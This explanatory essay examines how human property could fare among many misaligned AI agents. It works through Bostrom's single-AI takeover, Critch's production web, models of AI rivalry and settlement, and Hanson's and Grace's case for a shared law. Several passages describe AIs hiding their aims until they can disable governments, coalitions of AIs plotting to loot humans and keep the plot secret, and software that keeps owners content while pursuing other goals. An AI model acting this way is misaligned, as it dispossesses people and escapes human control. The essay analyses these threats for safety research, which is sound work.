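# Human claims to resources when many misaligned AI agents interact in markets and institutions

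## What a property claim rests on and how it can fail

Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have begun to ask what would happen to human property if AI agents did most of the world's trading, producing and governing. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, such as buying supplies or negotiating a contract. The question here concerns a world of many agents with different goals and roughly comparable power, where no agent can overrule the rest and none cares about people. Much of the older writing on AI risk instead imagines one system that seizes control of everything.

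Humans would start out owning nearly everything in a world of many misaligned AI agents. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Give AIs a Stake in the Future* that once AIs outcompete people economically, the whole human stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Without them, neither shares nor a tax-funded income would be worth anything. For example, an imaginary retired nurse, Marta, owns a house, holds shares in a company and has a right to a state pension.

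### Why an indifferent AI would want what people own

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions of misalignment and finds a common core. In all of them, a misaligned AI has goals, or behaves in ways, that people did not intend or would not want. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would therefore be misaligned, though nobody would lose property because of it. The property question needs the stronger definition in Thompson (2026), *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, where a misaligned AI gives zero weight to human welfare. Such an AI need not be hostile. In Thompson's example, its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own.

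Almost any goal that can never be completed gives an agent reason to acquire resources, just as making paperclips gives it reason to acquire zinc. *Institutional AI* (2026) includes the case of an agent that only computes digits of pi. There is always another digit, and each one takes computing time. Computing requires chips and electricity, which require minerals and land for power stations, and money buys all of these. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares computing power to food, since an agent can't do anything without it. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means.

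Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would serve its aims. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that gives no weight to human welfare lacks the first of those restraints, so the objection bears mostly on whether anyone will build such agents. Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments show that anyone will. He told GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a modern system understands more than the literal wording of its instructions, but it is weak evidence about what an agent does when nobody is asking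 it about ethics.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the convergence claim. He argues that power helps with most goals, but that we often can't tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is more precise for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but few would have that chance in a world of many evenly matched AIs. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect heavy demand for land and energy, but weaker reason to expect any particular agent to attempt a seizure.

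### Possession and the claim behind it

Marta physically possesses her house while she is inside it with the door locked. Her property claim is a right to use the house, keep others out and sell it, and it still holds when she is away for a month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) illustrates the difference with a factory owner whose employees occupy the plant. The owner can call the police, so she need not remove the employees herself or pay for the eviction.

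Marta's other two assets, her shares and her pension, have no physical form that anyone could guard. Some philosophers would not call a share property. Others would, because the holder can transfer it, but they would still exclude the pension, which is a claim on future taxes that Marta cannot sell. All three assets depend on records and on somebody willing to act on them. As *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* puts it, a property right often amounts to a row in a database that a state or a corporation runs. The right depends on the state's monopoly on violence, its capacity to monitor what happens, and its will to act as an independent enforcer.

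But police officers are people too, so we also need to explain why they turn up. The economist David Friedman, in *A Positive Account of Rights*, looks for the answer in commitments that do not need a state. Suppose a neighbour threatens to tip his rubbish over your fence unless you pay him five dollars a week. Dealing with the rubbish would cost you ten or twenty. Friedman predicts that you will still refuse, and will spend far more than five dollars a week fighting him, because paying once invites further demands. Neighbours know this about each other, so few of them make such threats.

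The line holds at zero dollars rather than five because zero is a focal point (or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling), an obvious dividing line that people can settle on without discussing it. In Friedman's standard example, two students must meet somewhere in New York without communicating; by his account, they went to the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Two bank robbers who each think they did most of the work will split the money evenly because an even split is also a focal point. But what stands out depends on who is looking. Asked to match a stranger's choice from a list of numbers, many people would pick 100, while two mathematicians might both pick 2, the only even prime. We therefore can't infer from human behavior that AI agents would see existing human titles as the obvious line, and would have to investigate whether they do.

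The threat behind a claim also has to be believable. In Thompson's simplest case, an AI can buy zinc or steal it, and people can then punish a theft or let it go. If the theft costs them 100 and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost 30, they will punish, so the AI foresees this and buys. If punishment would cost 300, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals. Friedman's householder spends more on resisting than the sum at stake because he expects further demands and wants a reputation for refusing them, whereas Thompson's people face the thief only once.

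Enforcement also affects what an owner gets from a peaceful sale. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side is left with if the talks fail. Suppose an automated company wants a strip of Marta's garden, worth 10,000 euros to her and 50,000 to the company. If the talks fail, she keeps the strip, so a deal creates a gain of 40,000, and an even split of that gain sets the price at 30,000. Now suppose the company could take the strip at a cost of 5,000 in legal trouble. Failed talks would then leave Marta with nothing and the company with 45,000. A deal would add only 5,000 to that total, and an even split would give her 2,500. The sale would involve no crime, but she would be worse off than if the company had never existed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, stresses the same problem for humanity as a whole. If bargaining fails,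 people can lose land, energy and materials to AI, so their disagreement point can lie well below what they had before AI.

### Expropriation, exclusion and dilution

Marta can lose what she has in three ways, and only expropriation breaks the rules in force.

| | House | Shares | State pension | Breaks the rules in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expropriation | Machines occupy the plot and the police do not come | Someone falsifies the share register | The treasury stops paying while the pension law still stands | Yes |
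| Exclusion | A new land law recognises only automated companies as owners | A new company law bars humans from holding shares | The legislature repeals the pension | No |
| Dilution with outbidding | The title stands, but she cannot afford to heat the house | Dividends arrive from a company that is a shrinking part of the economy | Payments arrive in full and buy less food | No |

When most people picture a property claim failing, they picture expropriation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an extreme case in which sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights, takes all physical capital and sets human incomes at any level it chooses, possibly zero. The paper assumes this does not happen, because no tax or benefit policy would matter if it did.

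Humans can be excluded without any theft if the rules change, or a new set of rules displaces the old one, so that they no longer count as owners. People have done this to each other. John Locke, whose account of property begins with labour, doubted whether hunting or nomadic peoples owned the land they moved across, and on that view a settler who fenced it took nothing from anybody. In the United States, the Homestead Act of 1862 opened land to settlers, and *A Model of Enclosures* (2023) lists among the Act's effects the displacement of existing rights holders, above all Native Americans, without compensation. Exclusion can overlap with expropriation. Where a constitution forbids taking property without compensation, a statute that cancels Marta's title breaches the constitution until someone changes it. The distinction still matters for defence, because a stronger police force that protects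 her against thieves may also evict her once the law has changed.

Under dilution, people keep legal title to everything they own, but the human share of all wealth falls because AI-held wealth grows faster. This does not harm Marta until she has to bid against the new money for something scarce, which is called outbidding. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version that ends in famine. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, until few people can afford food. The scenario is a story with no estimates of prices or dates, but each sale in it could be voluntary and lawful. Marta's house partly protects her, because she doesn't have to rent and the land under it gains value as bids rise, but she still has to buy food and electricity.

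### Share, living standard and control

Writers who disagree about whether humans would "lose" in such a world are often measuring different things: the human share of total wealth, people's absolute living standards, or human control over what happens to resources.

People's share of wealth can fall while their living standard rises. Suppose that people own 95 units of wealth and AIs own 5, that human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation, and that AI wealth grows by 20 per cent. After thirty years, people own about 231 units and AIs about 1,187. The human share has dropped from 95 per cent to 16, but people are 2.4 times as rich as before. The same can happen in Mohseni's model, where human welfare depends on the human share of resources multiplied by how productive those resources are in human hands. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people with a tenth of them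 are as well off as they were with all of them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable purchasing power while their influence on the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy, which can happen if AIs compete with them for land, energy and raw materials.

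The comfortable case can turn into the other. Suppose Marta's income grows as in the example, from 20,000 euros a year to about 48,500. At the start she spent half of it on food and energy and half on manufactured goods. Thirty years later, manufactured goods cost a tenth of what they did, and food and energy cost six times as much. Weighted by her old spending, her cost of living has roughly tripled, but that average understates how much harder it is for her to buy food and energy. Her former quantity of them now costs 60,000 euros, so her entire income would buy only about 81 per cent of it. Growth in her own wealth helps her buy anything that factories can multiply. For land, whose supply hardly changes, what she can buy depends much more on her share of everyone's purchasing power, which has collapsed.

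These price changes are invented, and cheaper energy or better farming could reverse them. Much of the disagreement about dilution is about which goods will stay scarce.

An owner can gradually lose control while the other two measures show no problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, private property gives the owner the authority to decide what to do with a thing, but law can take that authority away piece by piece. The owner of a historic building may be free to run it as a shop or a hotel but have no right to demolish it. If public agencies made enough of the other decisions too, the owner would be closer to a steward. Marta's shares could likewise keep paying dividends every quarter while AI managers decide what the company builds and for whom.

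How bad that would be depends on one's values. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* uses the phrase "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which people lose much of their relative wealth and decision-making authority without violence, while living alongside AIs. Kulveit and colleagues regard even a prosperous version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. However much one values being in charge, there is also a practical worry that whoever controls the legislature and the registries decides who counts as an owner. Marta could be 2.4 times as rich in year thirty and lose all of it in year thirty-one through a change in the law on which no human had a vote.

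## One AI that takes over, compared with a network of automated companies

Control of the legislature and the registries could pass to a single AI or to thousands of them. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition covers both cases, and it allows for a takeover that happens without an attack and without anyone planning it.

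### One AI with a decisive lead

The best-known account of takeover by one AI, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), starts with a race between AI projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who ask how many powerful AIs would survive such a race, quote his example of a project that leads by six months. Each project takes nine months to bring its AI from human level to a crossover point, where the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence, far beyond any human ability. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its nearest rival, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover point only in month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and resources to dominate the world.

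The leader still has to choose to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer its rivals. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that restrain people in that position would not restrain an AI. Few people would stake all they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing your only house hurts more than gaining a second one helps. An AI that values each extra paperclip equally has no such reason for caution. It would take the bet at a 51 per cent chance of winning, because it would end up with 1.02 times its present holdings on average.

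The AI hides its aims for as long as people could still switch it off. Once it expects to win, it disables every government, army and rival project that could stop it. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes a variant in which the AI stays hidden for a very long time, which it can do because it does not age. The morning after the takeover, the land registry may still list Marta as the owner of her house, but the AI now controls the police and courts that would enforce her claim. It can take the zinc from her gutters if it wants it, because nobody is left who could punish it.

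### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a takeover that has no single moment when AI seizes control. His "production web" story begins with several technology firms selling software that analyses a company's cash flow, messages and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their job. Companies that adopt it outcompete those that don't, so it spreads through almost every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

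The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly deal with each other. Suppliers of materials, property firms, builders and utilities trade with factories whose robots can make almost anything, until the group can run without outside input. Most of the remaining human staff leave with generous retirement packages. Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its own industry, but its software actually pursues whatever goals training left in a large, opaque network of parameters.

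For a while people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But human-run banks are slow, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Antitrust lawsuits fail because prices are falling. The law in the story, like US law today, relies on a consumer welfare standard, under which courts look for harm to consumers such as higher prices.

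By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the companies have well-defended facilities that supply people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with the steps in a different order, and it ends the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and the strict countries give way or decline. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and she catches up later.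 In the production web, competition pushes companies to keep producing, so replacing the software in one company would not stop the process.

The fastest version takes about two years and involves DAOs, or decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that hold money and make contracts without human managers. One DAO does well on the stock market, buys controlling shares in many large property companies and starts building free solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. House prices fall. Many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or second houses so that they won't campaign for regulation. Marta's title would remain safe throughout, and she would probably be very pleased with the changes.

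### Where the two scenarios differ

| | One AI seizes control | Production web |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | One AI | Many companies, none of which chooses the outcome |
| Does anyone break the rules? | Yes, openly, at the moment of seizure | Rarely, until late |
| Can people see it happening? | Only if they detect the preparations | They see the boom but struggle to tell where it leads |
| When could people resist? | Before the AI is ready | For years, at a rising cost |
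| What happens to titles? | They last as long as the AI chooses | They stay valid while the things people need run out |

*TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale AI risks by whose actions cause the harm, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. The production web involves many actors who are not unified and not trying to harm anyone, so an owner harmed by it has nobody to sue. Some of what happens in it is unlawful, though. In the fast version, armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons, and the public celebrates the disarmament.

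Stopping a single AI might only require shutting down one project, if someone knew about it early enough. In the production web, people can see that something is going on without secret intelligence, but acting on it means giving up free houses and cheap goods. In the version with automated banks, governments conclude that a shutdown would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

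Only some of the resources that run out in Critch's ending have owners. Farmland owners could refuse to sell, but nobody owns the oxygen in the air, so even perfectly enforcing every existing property right would not protect it. To protect it, people would need a government that could still regulate the companies.

When several AIs are similarly powerful, one that steals has to consider how the others will respond. An AI that discovers a rival's plot might report it to people, which weakens the rival and earns trust. Other AIs could also refuse to trade with a thief. Such a boycott could deter even the zinc theft in Thompson's example, which people decide is not worth punishing. But the other AIs need their own reason to join, such as not wanting the thief to grow, and an AI with that motive would be just as happy to have the zinc itself. Even without theft, competition works against people,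 because a company that leaves fields to farmers grows more slowly than one that covers them with more profitable solar panels.

### The objection that each company is simply misaligned

Readers who commented on Critch's post objected that each of his companies is misaligned by itself, in the familiar sense that its software does not do what the owners want. The failure does not depend on there being many companies. They argued that a company with aligned software would automate just as quickly, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently, but would pay its profits to its shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest so much, but not why the owners never get anything back. An aligned chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading.

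Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive checks in with the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act alone more often, even after it warns that its decisions will drift from what they want. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes agreement harder. He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision had a 99.99 per cent chance of being harmless, the chance that 10,000 independent decisions were all harmless would be only 37 per cent. The network as a whole could then be misaligned with humanity while each part satisfied the people around it enough that they left it running.

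The critics answered that software that keeps you happy today while drifting further from what you want is a clear case of misalignment. They also doubted that governments would do nothing, because a handful of states control much of the world economy and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die.

Looking after people also costs a company little. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year, while another gives 1 per cent of its returns to people and grows by 19.8 per cent. After thirty years, the second company is only about 5 per cent smaller. Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny but thought that ruthless companies could gain a larger advantage early on. In the same exchange, he put the chance of extinction this century through such a race between two or more cultures at 10 per cent or more, and the chance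 of a takeover by one AI at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures were personal judgements rather than results from a model.

The critics have the stronger argument about causes. The companies in the story have opaque goals almost from the start, and the ending is hard to reach if their software is reliably loyal to its owners. But if the AIs are already indifferent to people, the story still describes a way for owners to lose what they need without any company intending it, and correcting one company would leave the others in place.

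### Would many AIs stay many?

A world of many AIs could turn into a world with one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how likely that is the "polarity problem". Their basic model has two AIs, and three durations decide the outcome: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack that permanently disables its rival, how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. The leader ends up alone if

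attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the rival starts 15 days late and needs 3 days to prepare. Its defence is ready on day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days comes too late. If the rival instead starts 60 days late and the attack takes 6 days, the leader wins easily. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add random variation to each duration, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 per cent in the first case and close to 100 per cent in the second.

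In their model, how long AIs take to become powerful makes no difference, since a longer wait delays attack and defence equally. Bostrom disagrees, because in his example the leader pulls further ahead as progress speeds up. Their result assumes that a completed defence holds however much stronger the attacker is. They tentatively expect attackers to have the advantage, partly because an attacker in cybersecurity needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to find nearly all of them. Heavy investment may shift the balance towards defence.

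An AI that could win may still prefer not to fight. Suppose it values sole control at 100, peaceful coexistence at 40 and a failed attack at 0, because the survivors would retaliate or stop trading with it. It attacks only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an illustration in which the chance of success against a single rival is 92 per cent or more. At 92 per cent, if each fight is independent, the chance of beating ten rivals is about 43 per cent, and the chance of beating eleven is just below the 40 per cent threshold. The attacker would also have to divide its resources between more targets. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has even more reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be preparing to attack it.

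New rivals can make it dangerous for an AI to wait, however. Suppose an AI starts alone with a 1 per cent chance of overpowering humanity, and this chance doubles every year. The number of comparable AIs grows by half every year, and after humanity's defeat each is equally likely to win the fight among them. After six years, the chance of overpowering humanity is 64 per cent and there are about eleven AIs, so the first AI's overall chance is 5.6 per cent, which is still better than 1 per cent. If the number of AIs tripled every year instead, its overall chance would fall from the start, and it would do best to attack at once, with only a 1 per cent chance of success. There would then be many failed attacks, which would give people plenty of warning. The calculation assumes that every AI wants everything and none will share.

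Rival AIs could also block each other for a long time. If one comes close to taking over, the others stand to lose everything, so they have reason to join forces against it and even to help people resist it. Once they have defeated it, another may try and meet the same resistance. People would benefit from this only if the leading AI's plan also threatened the other AIs, since a plan that hurt only people would not provoke the same response.

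Fighting is wasteful, so the AIs might settle instead. Suppose two equally strong AIs contest 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 from a war and 50 from an even split. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such deals would hold, and cite the political scientist James Fearon on why wars happen even when both sides would gain from settling. Each side has reason to bluff about its strength, and the weaker side gains little from a concession if the stronger one can still attack afterwards.

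The two AIs could avoid this problem by building a joint successor, a new AI that pursues both of their goals in agreed proportions. They would hand it everything they own and shut down, so neither would be left to break the deal. They would need to verify what they were building, perhaps by inspecting each other's code. If they succeeded, they would have merged without a war, and people could no longer play them off against each other.

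DAOs can also settle with each other by dividing territory. In Critch's fast version, three DAOs that are covering the planet with factories agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own. They remain separate and respect each other's territory, but they set no sector aside for people.

Counting AI agents can also overstate the number of separate parties. *Tales of takeover in CCF world* discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson in which people hand control of large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with near-human abilities. If these assistants are all copies of one model and want the same outcome, no matter which copy brings it about, they have nothing to fight over and amount to one party. If a copy that runs a construction company wanted Marta's garden, the copy that runs the land registry would have no reason to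 object. But copies that each wanted resources for themselves would still compete.

Copies of a model can fail together even without a common plan. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that one unusual input can cause the same error in every agent at once, and that a human overseer may mistake the shared error for independent agreement. Unlike a copy, a new version of a model may have goals that developers have changed, which would give the old version reason to treat its replacement as a rival.

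### Whether several powers help people whose values none of them holds

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer among many AIs that stay separate than under a single AI. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single AI that takes over would probably not share them, but about a tenth of the AIs in a large population would. This argument doesn't apply if none of the AIs cares about people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that people could keep some influence as junior members of coalitions, as small states do, which could work even if the AIs are indifferent to them. They concede that a long war between AIs could kill people as bystanders.

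A more pessimistic argument is based on "value fragility", the idea that a future optimised very hard for one set of values will be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. Having several AIs might not help. If they divided up the universe, one might fill its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. Someone who cares about none of these would be no better off than with paperclips alone. And if the AIs pooled their goals in a joint successor, it would still have the wrong values.

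The reasons offered so far for expecting several powerful AIs to be better than one are not very strong. One of the AIs might happen to share a given person's exact values, but this is unlikely. Rivals might stop each other from pursuing their goals to extremes, but each would still get as much as it could. Constant conflict between agents with different aims might also produce something healthier than any of them would alone, though it is unclear why people in particular should like the result.

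But the pessimistic argument is about people who have no power, and Marta starts out with a house and shares. She doesn't need any AI to share her values as long as she can keep some resources and decide how to use them. So it matters how much the AIs would gain by taking what people have. Suppose ten AIs own 8 units each and people own the remaining 20. An AI that defeated everyone would go from 8 units to 100, so if failure would cost it everything, it would try at any chance of success above 8 per cent. But it would face nine other AIs as well as humanity. If all ten joined forces against people, they would be much more likely to succeed, but each would go only from 8 units to 10, so each would want a chance of success above 80 per cent before it joined.

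If the human share later fell to 5 units and the AIs owned 9.5 each, the required chance would rise to 95 per cent. The AIs would then gain less by robbing people, but people would also have fewer resources to defend themselves.

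## Hanson's proposal to rely on law that AIs keep among themselves

Once people own only a small share of the world, a coalition of AIs would gain very little by robbing them, but AIs that give people no weight might do it even so. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that law could hold such AIs back. He had asked a class of law and economics undergraduates what kind of robots they would want, and most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly accepted that robots might become very powerful, but insisted that they must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked that it matters more whether robots and people share a law that keeps the peace between them.

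### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson thinks that if you had to move to another country, you would want one where people pay for your skills, the things you like are cheap and nobody is likely to rob or kill you. He doubts that you would look for sickly or dim-witted inhabitants, or compare countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs. If you were moving there to retire, the demand for your skills would hardly matter. Marta could live well among people whose politics and religion baffle her, as long as they honour her bank balance.

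While robots are about as capable as people, Hanson wants them to be able and law-abiding, because people will trade with them. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees, with little to sell but with savings that could buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich economy. For this to work, robots should keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. Robots that don't care about people would have little reason to maintain a law that protected only people, but they would maintain one that protects them from each other, and would lose little by letting it cover people too.

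The philosopher David Chalmers warned that people could not expect to survive in the long run under a superintelligence that valued science but was neutral about human existence. Hanson replied in April 2010, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs. He argued that each side only has to know what behaviour to expect from the other, and that different tastes can even help, since rich newcomers who love mountains will leave the sea views to existing residents.

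Hanson concedes that newcomers may outbid people for scarce things. When cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep. People, unlike horses, can save, and he thinks that modest savings could support many descendants if interest rates stay high and property rights hold. For example, 10,000 euros growing at 5 per cent a year after inflation becomes about 115,000 after fifty years. Whether that would be enough to live on would depend on the prices of food and land by then.

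The researcher Katja Grace gives a practical reason to prefer law. An AI's maker may know what values it has, but everyone else has to trust the maker's account. The AI's behaviour may not reveal much, because people can't easily predict how something cleverer than they are will pursue its goals. Similarly, an inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its staff toilet breaks, but could hardly establish whether its policy on breaks was the best one by society's values. Grace concludes in *Novel opinions*, a summary of her blog posts, that most people would do better to rely on rules than on values. The exception is an AI that improves so suddenly that it controls everything almost at once. Its values would then matter most, but she thinks such a jump is unlikely.

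### Why the strong might side with the weak

Readers asked Hanson why robots would keep obeying the law once they could exterminate people. He replied a day later, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that everyone else could already gang up on retirees and take what they own, but organising this would take a lot of effort and would make it easier to organise the next attack on some other group. He had made the same argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about computer copies of human brains, or "uploads". There he wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might be next, and some of the short people's best friends are tall.

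Grace at first found it unlikely that law could restrain a much more powerful AI. The AI would seem to gain by robbing a person whenever his property, minus the cost of taking it, was worth more than anything he might produce with it. She later decided that this reasoning ignores everyone else. In a group without law, where no agent is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. Law lets a very large group escape this cycle because its members commit in advance to help whoever is attacked. This commitment can protect even a completely powerless victim if enough powerful agents keep it.

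Grace uses "law" to mean this commitment, not whatever is in the statute book. In her example, politicians make it legal to steal from Lebanese people. She would count that as breaking the law, because a powerful group would be abandoning the agreement to protect everyone. By the same standard, a new land law that cancelled Marta's title would break the commitment, and whatever deters open theft should also help deter exclusion.

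Grace gives two reasons why such a commitment might last among agents of any kind. First, anyone who wants to break it has to win over a majority before the rest find out. Each agent they approach can report them, and even one that keeps quiet risks punishment. A bigger conspiracy is also more likely to leak and will look more dangerous to everyone outside it. Second, after one successful looting, every agent has more reason to expect another and to join in when it comes, so some of today's looters would probably be among the next victims.

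Human societies may also hold together because people feel compassion and tend to conform, and AIs might do neither. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that voters care about their own elderly and sick relatives, which protects those groups regardless of the law. The uploads in Hanson's essay would presumably have kept such feelings, since they would act like the people whose brains they copied. AIs that give no weight to human welfare would have no human friends or relatives they wanted to protect. Conformity keeps people loyal to the existing order, but it also makes them switch sides faster once enough others have switched, so it could either stabilize or undermine that order.

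Grace suggests separating the effect of law from that of compassion by looking at people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she has not studied the question in depth. Several of Hanson's readers thought history was evidence against him, because genocide and war have been common. One of them estimated that governments may have killed 250 million people in the twentieth century, but still sided with Hanson because an average person was far more likely to die of illness. That average covers many groups, most of which nobody attacked in a given year, whereas humanity would be a single group for which one defeat would be decisive.

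### Ten AIs and the property of humans

Suppose ten AIs have power 10 each and all humans together have power 1. Five AIs could not rob the humans if everyone else defended them, because their combined power of 50 would face 51. Six could. Human property is worth 20, so each of the six would get about 3.3. Each AI already owns 50. If taking part gives an AI an extra chance q of becoming a victim later and losing its 50, looting pays only when

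20 / 6 > q × 50,

which means that q has to be below about 6.7 per cent. This limit is simply the value of human property, 20, divided by the 300 that the six looters already own. If every AI became ten times richer while human property stayed at 20, the limit would fall to 0.67 per cent. So dilution would make people less tempting to rob.

If robbing the humans made one more robbery certain, and each of the ten AIs was equally likely to be the victim, q would be 10 per cent. Each looter would gain 3.3 and expect to lose 5, so it would do better to leave the humans alone.

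But an AI might also be one of the robbers the second time. If six of the nine remaining AIs shared the victim's 50, each would get about 8.3. Before anyone knows who the victim will be, an AI's expected winnings from the second robbery are about 5, which cancels its expected loss. An AI that values every unit of wealth equally would then have no reason to fear the precedent.

The argument therefore works only if conflict is wasteful, as Grace assumes. Suppose that after the first robbery every AI has to spend a tenth of its wealth on guarding the rest. Each then gains 3.3 but spends 5, whether or not anyone attacks it. Lost trade and abandoned long-term plans would add to the loss. These losses are a stronger deterrent than the fear of being robbed next, because they also deter an AI that is willing to gamble.

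The organiser of the plot would still have to recruit five other AIs. If each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is about 59 per cent. An organiser who would lose its 50 if discovered and gain only 3.3 if successful would need about a 94 per cent chance of secrecy for the plot to be worth trying, so each recruit's chance of reporting would have to be below about 1.3 per cent. Secrecy would be much harder among a hundred such AIs, because the organiser would need fifty recruits. If each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting, the plan would stay secret only about once in 200 attempts.

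These figures are based on each AI being a separate party that might report the others. If the six were copies of one model with a common aim, the organiser would not need to recruit the others. Hanson predicted that a large share of contract lawyers could one day be copies of a single upload. He expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and the protection that law offers people would depend partly on which kind became dominant.

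People could do little of the reporting themselves. Hanson expects a well-integrated group to hear about any proposal to rob it early enough to retaliate or suggest a different victim. One of his readers replied that uploads might think and coordinate several thousand times faster than people, who would then hear of the plan only once it was under way. An AI outside the plot could keep up, but people would need it to have its own reasons for raising the alarm.

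### The danger of a clear line

A clear line between humans and AIs would weaken both of Grace's deterrents. If every AI can see where society would split, the line serves as a focal point, and each AI can expect the others to join an attack on humans without discussing it. The plotters then need fewer conversations that someone could report. The line also makes robbing humans look like a special case, because if no similar line divides the AIs from each other, they can do it without expecting one of them to be robbed next.

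In the example, suppose the line reduces the chance of a second robbery from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. If we count only the risk of becoming the victim, as in the first calculation, the expected gain from looting is now greater than the expected loss.

| | No clear line | Clear line between humans and AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a second robbery | 100% | 20% |
| Each AI's chance of being the victim (q) | 10% | 2% |
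| Expected loss | 5 | 1 |
| Gain from robbing humans | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Net result for each looter | −1.7 | +2.3 |

Spending on guards would also fall, because AIs that regard humans as an exception would not need to arm against each other. The argument therefore depends heavily on how AIs would interpret the first robbery, and the 20 per cent figure is invented.

The line between humans and AIs seems as clear as any. Humans need food and oxygen, while AIs need chips and electricity. People already draw this line. When Hanson asked his students what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges.

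Grace advises blurring the line between humans and AIs. A wide variety of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and many small ties of trade and friendship would make it less obvious where one group ends and another begins. She thinks the worst choice would be to build in a division from the start by giving humans and AIs different laws or separate legal systems, as if they were foreign nations.

Hanson had reached similar conclusions about uploads. He advised against banishing them to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as slaves, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. He thought uploads should lend and sell to each other through the same institutions that they use with ordinary people. The law would have to let uploads own property, which some legal scholars now propose for AIs.

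For Marta, the advice would mean that the same land registry records her house and an AI company's warehouse under the same rules. It would also help if an AI bank held a mortgage on the house, because the bank would lose its security if somebody cancelled her title. Ordinary trade protects her less, because if all she can offer is the income from her property, an AI that takes the property gets the income as well.

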